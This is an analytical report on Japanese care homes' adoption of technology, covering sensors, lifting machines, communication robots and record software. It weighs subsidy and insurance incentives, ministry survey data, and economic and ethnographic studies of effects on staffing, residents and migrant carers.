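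An agency can prepare for the end of a companion's service before it hands out the first device. It can require the maker to give several months' notice and return recorded memories to users, and it can have an ordinary alarm ready for anyone who relied on the companion to call for help. It could also let people keep a Hyodol that no longer talks, since they can still dress it and tuck it in. Because the agency knows who received a companion, it can phone them in the week the service stops.

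## What Japanese care homes bought, and what happened to the work

In autumn 2025, more than half of Japan's residential care services had record-keeping software and nearly half had monitoring sensors, but fewer than one in six had a machine for lifting residents. The state had offered larger purchase subsidies for lifting machines than for sensors. Older people get an ElliQ or a Hyodol from a public agency, but care homes choose their own equipment and pay part of the price, so their purchases are a fair guide to what managers find useful, though state incentives also influence what they buy.

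### Subsidies, insurance payments and staffing rules

Prefectures subsidise the purchase of devices. Chiba Prefecture pays three quarters of the price, up to 1 million yen for a lifting or bathing machine and up to 300,000 yen for most other devices. It also limits the total subsidy. In one of its examples, a home buys 40 sensors at 200,000 yen each and spends 4 million yen on the network they need. Three quarters of the cost would be 9 million yen, but the limit is 7.5 million, so the home pays the remaining 4.5 million.

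Since 2024, Japan's long-term care insurance has also paid a monthly supplement to homes that use technology and report the results. Hyogo Prefecture lists the equipment that counts: monitoring devices, intercoms or similar tools for staff, and software for care records. Lifting machines are not on the list. A home needs one of the listed technologies to receive the lower tier of the supplement, and all of them, with monitoring for every resident, to receive the upper tier.

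The supplement is small. When it began, the lower tier was worth about 100 yen per resident per month and the upper tier about 1,000 yen. A home with 80 residents would receive about 960,000 yen a year at the upper tier. Sensors for all of them would cost about 12 million yen at the median price of 150,000 yen each. Even with a subsidy of 7.5 million yen, the supplement would take nearly five years to cover the remaining 4.5 million yen.

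In August 2025, 31.9 percent of special nursing homes claimed the lower tier and 2.8 percent the upper one, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. Among all types of services claiming the lower tier, 61.6 percent said it was difficult to install monitoring for every resident, and 37.8 percent said the payment was too small for the effort. One health facility questioned whether every bed needed a sensor. Its doubt was reasonable, because a rule that rewards complete coverage encourages homes to monitor residents who sleep soundly or would rather not have a sensor.

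The 2024 reform also required residential services to set up productivity committees within three years and relaxed the staffing rule for some homes, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. The relaxed rule applies to "specified facilities", which are mainly private care homes. They normally need at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. A home that uses technology and shows that it has protected both residents and staff may have 0.9 per three residents, or 27 workers instead of 30 for 90 residents.

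By mid-January 2026, only 27 of about 6,000 specified facilities had notified the authorities that they were using this rule. Of those not using it, 38.2 percent said they were not considering such low staffing. One home using the rule had introduced an eight-hour night shift alongside its sixteen-hour one, and staff could now take naps. But its managers found it hard to draw up rotas, partly because staff were anxious about nights with few people on duty.

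So far, few homes have openly used technology to go below the old staffing minimum. The others may not have given all the time they saved to residents, since a home with more staff than the minimum can cut staff without applying.

### What homes had, and what they stopped using

The ministry's figures come from a survey sent to 19,606 services between September and November 2025, of which 6,875 (35.1 percent) replied. The survey combined a random sample of each type of service with a second sample of services that claimed technology-related payments. The ownership figures below exclude the second sample and cover 2,565 residential and overnight services. The other columns include both samples and every type of service, so they over-represent services that claimed those payments.

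| Device | Residential services that had it | Owners that had stopped using it | Owners that noticed less strain on staff | Owners that noticed better care | Average price in yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping and similar software | 56.4% | 0.3% | No figure | No figure | 4.65 million (whole system) |
| Monitoring sensors | 47.2% | 1.8% | 78.2% | 42.5% | 254,000 |
| Bathing machines | 26.2% | 2.7% | 90.8% | 56.2% | 3.32 million |
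| Intercoms and similar tools | 22.3% | 4.7% | 65.6% | 52.1% | No figure |
| Transfer devices | 15.8% | 18.7% | 83.9% | 33.2% | 570,000 |
| Mobility devices | 4.4% | 11.8% | 78.2% | 52.3% | 518,000 |
| Communication robots | 2.9% | 18.8% | 45.0% | 67.0% | 394,000 |
| Toileting devices | 2.2% | 12.8% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 418,000 |

Price does not explain why sensors are more common than transfer devices. With Chiba's subsidy, a home would pay about 143,000 yen for an average-priced transfer device and 63,000 yen for a sensor, but it needs dozens of sensors and could start with one or two lifting machines. The insurance supplement explains only part of the difference, because sensors had already reached 30.0 percent of residential services in fiscal 2022, two years before the supplement began. The ministry's figure for software in fiscal 2022 was 10.2 percent. The rise to 56.4 percent in three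 years is so steep that respondents may have started counting programs they had not counted before.

Carers at Sakura resisted lifting machines, but care staff elsewhere have sometimes proposed buying such equipment. When asked what led them to buy a transfer or mobility device, 49.2 percent of services mentioned a proposal from care staff, compared with 33.9 percent for sensors. But only 126 services answered the question about transfer and mobility devices, and all were still using one.

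Of the 1,292 services with no technology, 67.9 percent gave the purchase price as a reason and 48.8 percent the running costs. But when the ministry asked those that had never applied for a subsidy why not, the most common answer, from 49.4 percent, was that there was no device they wanted, which a more generous subsidy would not change.

James Wright's interviews suggested that homes largely stopped using care robots within a few months, but in the survey, about four fifths of the services that had bought transfer devices or communication robots still used them. The survey may understate how many stopped, because a manager might not mention a machine put in storage years earlier, and a service counts as a user even if only one carer uses the device for one resident. Still, the difference between the 18.7 percent that stopped using transfer devices and the 1.8 percent that stopped using sensors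 is too large for such errors to explain.

### The Care Work Foundation's survey

The Care Work Foundation's annual survey of care employers covered 8,955 establishments and asked which technologies they used daily as of 1 October 2025. The French news site Actu Alt Plus reports the results in *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026). Among residential establishments, 66.7 percent used bed sensors daily and 9.1 percent used transfer aids. Among establishments of all types, 1.0 percent used conversational robots daily.

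The two surveys roughly agree on transfer aids once ownership is separated from daily use. In the ministry's survey, 15.8 percent of residential services owned a transfer device. About 80 percent of owners still used it, and about 82 percent of those using transfer or mobility devices used them almost every day. Multiplying the three figures suggests that 10.3 percent of services used a transfer device almost daily, close to the foundation's 9.1 percent.

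The figures for sensors are harder to reconcile, because the foundation found more daily users than the ministry found owners. This is most likely because the two surveys covered different mixes of services. The ministry's residential category includes short stays, group homes and small centres where people sometimes spend the night. Ownership is much higher in large institutions. 90.5 percent of special nursing homes had at least one of the technologies in the survey, compared with 59.8 percent of group homes. The questions may also have differed. Most people would call a mat that rings when someone gets up a bed sensor, but it may not fit the ministry's description of a monitoring system with an outside connection.

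The 47.2 percent reported by the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare is probably somewhat higher than the actual share of residential services with sensors, because it appears to pool the replies without weighting them. Group homes, which own less technology than most residential services, made up about 7 percent of the residential replies but are about a quarter of such services in the sampling table of the ministry's full report.

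### Benefits for staff and for residents

Managers were much more likely to notice a benefit for staff than for residents. The gap was largest for transfer devices, where 83.9 percent of owners noticed less strain on staff and 33.2 percent noticed better care. The ministry's "better care" answer covers quality of care broadly, so the 33.2 percent does not measure independence. The pattern was reversed for communication robots, where two thirds of owners noticed better care, although almost a fifth had stopped using the robots.

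The ministry asked about independence more directly when it surveyed services about their productivity committees. Of 4,335 services with a committee, 60.1 percent said it had helped them work on productivity, and 9.9 percent said they could now support users' independence and give more individual care. The question was about committees rather than devices, but homes use these committees to discuss their technology, and few seem to have become better able to support users' independence as a result.

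Services that claimed the insurance supplement gave similar answers. Among 3,162 of them, 61.2 percent reported less strain on staff, 22.3 percent fewer accidents or near misses, and 19.0 percent better sleep for residents. Only 12.4 percent thought the technology had helped prevent staff from leaving. These are the impressions of managers whose services receive money for using the technology.

In the survey, 2,682 services employed care assistants, who mostly clean, make beds and prepare meals. Of these services, 78.5 percent agreed that the assistants had reduced care workers' physical strain, about the same share as noticed less strain with sensors. One health facility said that its assistants talked with residents more than the regular staff did, because they spent more time in the dining and day rooms. Developers are now building robots for some of these chores. *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는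 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은* (서, October 2026) described a robot in Japan that shook out a T-shirt and spread it on the floor. Its developers wanted it to take over work that care workers need not do themselves. If a laundry robot replaced an assistant, residents could lose someone to talk to.

### Care records and AI care planning

In the ministry's survey, managers also reported that full-time staff spend an average of 70 percent of their working time on direct work with users and 30 percent on everything else, such as records and cleaning. To meet the government's target of a 20 percent cut in working time without reducing direct care, homes would have to eliminate two thirds of the other work. Bed sensors and lifting machines cannot achieve that, because they mostly affect direct care. Software that shortens paperwork could contribute more.

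Vogt and König reached a similar view after visiting four care homes in 2019. Staff there were reluctant to use robotic devices, but information technology saved time. The visits usually lasted half a day and the researchers spoke mainly with managers, so they learned more about what managers expected and had noticed than about how carers worked on an ordinary shift.

Staff at Benesse, a large care company, were also sceptical of electronic records at first. The company trained representatives from each home, who then taught their colleagues during normal work. Use increased over time, and nurses, doctors and physiotherapists could exchange information about a resident faster. Staff need time to learn new software, as they do with Hug, but only a mistake with Hug can leave a resident suspended mid-lift.

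Vogt and König also cite a 2018 survey in which 52.3 percent of care workers in workplaces with robotic devices or information technology were satisfied with their job, compared with 45.6 percent elsewhere. They attribute the difference to the technology, but it could equally arise because well-run homes both buy equipment and treat their staff better.

Care staff have so far used AI mainly for paperwork. In Japan, care managers write the plan that determines which services an older person living at home receives. One care-management office told the ministry that AI tools, including automatic transcription, had greatly reduced the time it spent on records and left staff more time to think. That helps clients if care managers use the time to find out what clients want. Using AI to draft the plan itself would be riskier, because the draft can only reflect wishes that somebody has recorded.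 A client who would like to go back to her old choir may get the usual two days at a day centre if nobody has asked her about singing.

According to クラウド Watch's *パナソニックHD、AIとセンサーで介護現場を支援する「予兆ソリューション」を開発* (2026), Panasonic has developed AI that uses sensors to detect early signs of changes in an older person's condition. In October 2026 it began a trial with a social welfare corporation to see whether the system is useful and practical in daily care. AMED, the research agency, has been funding homes to introduce several technologies as a package and measure the return on investment. A review by NTT Data Institute of Management Consulting (2025) aimed to compare the results by type of service, size and region, because homes differ greatly in how far they have got with the technology.

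### The economic studies of robots and staffing

The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found that robots increased employment in the Japanese nursing homes they studied, but the strength of the evidence depends on how they compared the homes.

Comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading. A home that cannot find staff may buy robots instead, which would make robots appear to reduce staffing, while a rich home may buy robots and hire more people, which would make them appear to increase it. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) therefore used regional differences in subsidies to estimate the effect of robots, an approach economists call the instrumental variable method. Suppose that 40 percent of homes have robots where subsidies are generous and 30 percent where they are not, and that homes in the generous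 regions employ 0.5 more part-time carers on average. If the subsidies affect staffing only by leading homes to buy robots, the extra 10 percent of homes must account for the whole difference. The estimated effect of robots is then 0.5 divided by 0.10, or five more part-time carers per home.

With this method, Eggleston and colleagues found that robots made it easier for homes to keep staff and increased the number of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts. The weak point is the assumption that subsidies affect staffing only through robots, since a prefecture that pays for robots may also pay for recruitment campaigns or training. In the example, if such measures added 0.2 carers per home, the estimated effect of robots would be two carers too high, because the method divides the difference in staffing by 0.10. The result also applies only to homes that bought robots because of a subsidy,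 not to those that would have bought them anyway.

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, surveyed homes repeatedly about which robots they used and for which tasks. The surveys took place in early 2020 and in 2022, according to a summary by the American think tank ITIF, *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024). Following homes over time removes the influence of anything about them that stays the same, such as their location. Homes that adopted robots tended to increase employment and keep more of their staff. The association was strongest for monitoring robots and for non-regular care workers, meaning those without a permanent full-time contract. Productivity and revenue rose by 2 percent.

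Residents in homes that adopted robots also had fewer pressure ulcers, and staff used physical restraints less. The reduction in restraint may be the most important result for residents, because restraints take away nearly all of a person's control over her body. However, the result does not show what replaced the restraints. A home would also report less restraint if carers now used bed alarms to keep residents in bed.

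Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston report in their research brief that robots which help residents move were associated with more falls. They suggest that problems can arise when frail people use new technology to become more mobile. Some of the additional falls may happen because residents walk more, and a resident might accept that risk if asked. But if the device is poorly designed or staff have not shown her how to use it, she takes the risk without gaining much independence.

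Studying the same homes twice does not rule out the effects of other changes that happened alongside the robots. A new manager might buy sensors, end the use of restraints and improve relations among staff in the same year. This is a realistic concern because employers with falling staff turnover in a 2023 Care Work Foundation survey named better relationships at work as the main reason. The Covid-19 pandemic also began between the two surveys and affected hiring, infection control and residents' health, though not equally in every home. ITIF's claim that the quality of care "improved immensely" in homes with robots is much too strong for an association of this kind.

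Even a modest reduction in turnover would be valuable. Hyogo Prefecture cites a 2019 survey in which employers paid recruitment agencies an average of 501,000 yen per care worker hired. If sensors help a home keep one more carer, avoiding that fee saves almost enough to buy two sensors at the full average price.

Technology has not ended the staff shortage. In late 2025, 64.0 percent of special nursing homes said they were short of staff, down from 69.0 percent a year earlier, according to the Welfare and Medical Service Agency's *2025年度特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査結果* (2026). But the average shortfall among homes with a shortage rose from 3.6 people to 5.5. The agency surveyed 3,342 welfare corporations, mostly its own borrowers, and a quarter of them replied.

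### Wright on displaced work and migrant carers

In a 2019 article about his fieldwork at Sakura, Wright argues that the three robots there "displaced rather than replaced human labor". Carers had at least as much work as before, but spent some of their time on the machines. He concludes that the robots raised overall costs, in addition to the loss of skill he saw with Pepper.

Sensors and intercoms also create new tasks for staff. One health facility told the ministry that some residents set off its monitoring alerts so often that staff had to keep going to their rooms. It used a subsidy to buy cameras so that staff could check on residents before walking over. Another facility regularly paid to repair intercoms and had to replace any that fell into water. Both facilities kept the equipment, and the second said it was worth the cost. A device can therefore be worth keeping even if it creates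 new tasks. At Sakura, Hug and Pepper did not save enough work elsewhere to make up for the tasks they created.

Wright's article also questions the common assumption, encouraged by politicians, that Japan must choose between robots and foreign carers. In 2006, a senior member of the governing party told one of the researchers behind the Vogt and König study that Japan would not need foreign workers because its robots would prevent any shortage in care. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare now lists both improving productivity and recruiting foreign staff among its measures.

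Wright thinks robots like Pepper could make it easier to employ migrants by making care "culturally odorless", or less dependent on a carer's knowledge of Japanese language and customs. He fears employers could then treat carers as interchangeable and offer them lower pay and less secure jobs. Some engineers he met doubted that foreigners could fit into Japanese care, but he found this view much less common among the carers and residents at Sakura.

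The best evidence that technology helps migrant carers comes from software. Managers told Vogt and König that foreign carers found typing Japanese much easier than writing the characters by hand, and that Japanese colleagues no longer had to correct the carers' handwritten notes. The job still requires the skills that matter to residents, such as washing a frightened man without hurting him, and these don't depend on writing characters from memory. Carers who spend less time on notes can also use those skills more.

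There is little evidence on whether employers will use such tools to pay less. Vogt and König note that the Health Ministry agreed to accept foreign care workers only if they had the same qualifications and wages as Japanese colleagues. That rule protects migrants if the authorities enforce it, but it does not stop pay from falling for everyone. The 2021 version of the study by Eggleston and her colleagues found that regular nurses' monthly wages fell with robot adoption. The economists considered this consistent with a lighter workload, though Wright might see it as an early sign of what he predicted.

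### Whether the two kinds of evidence conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the researchers studied different devices. Wright watched a lifting machine, a robotic seal and a humanoid. In the economists' data, the link with employment and retention was strongest for monitoring devices. The ministry's survey found that homes rarely own lifting machines and communication robots, and are much more likely to give them up than monitoring devices. Sakura's decision to return its three robots was therefore not unusual, and a similar home could have kept its bed sensors for years.

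The growth in non-regular employment is compatible with both accounts. Sensors may make night work less frightening for part-timers, who then stay longer. Or homes may use more part-timers because sensors and software let them manage with people who know the residents less well. A head count is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Researchers would also need to know the new workers' pay and training, how long they stayed, and whether they replaced permanent staff.

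The two sides do disagree about how robots affected carers' time with residents. The economists report that carers in homes with robots shifted their effort to "human touch" tasks, whereas Wright saw carers at Sakura lose time for conversation. The economists relied on surveys of the homes, and a manager who has spent millions of yen on sensors may believe, without having checked, that carers now sit with residents more often. Wright watched carers work, but in one home that had each robot for only six weeks, so staff had little practice with them. An observer could settle the matter by timing how long carers talk with residents before a home buys sensors and again a year later, when the novelty has worn off and the home has decided how many people to put on each shift.
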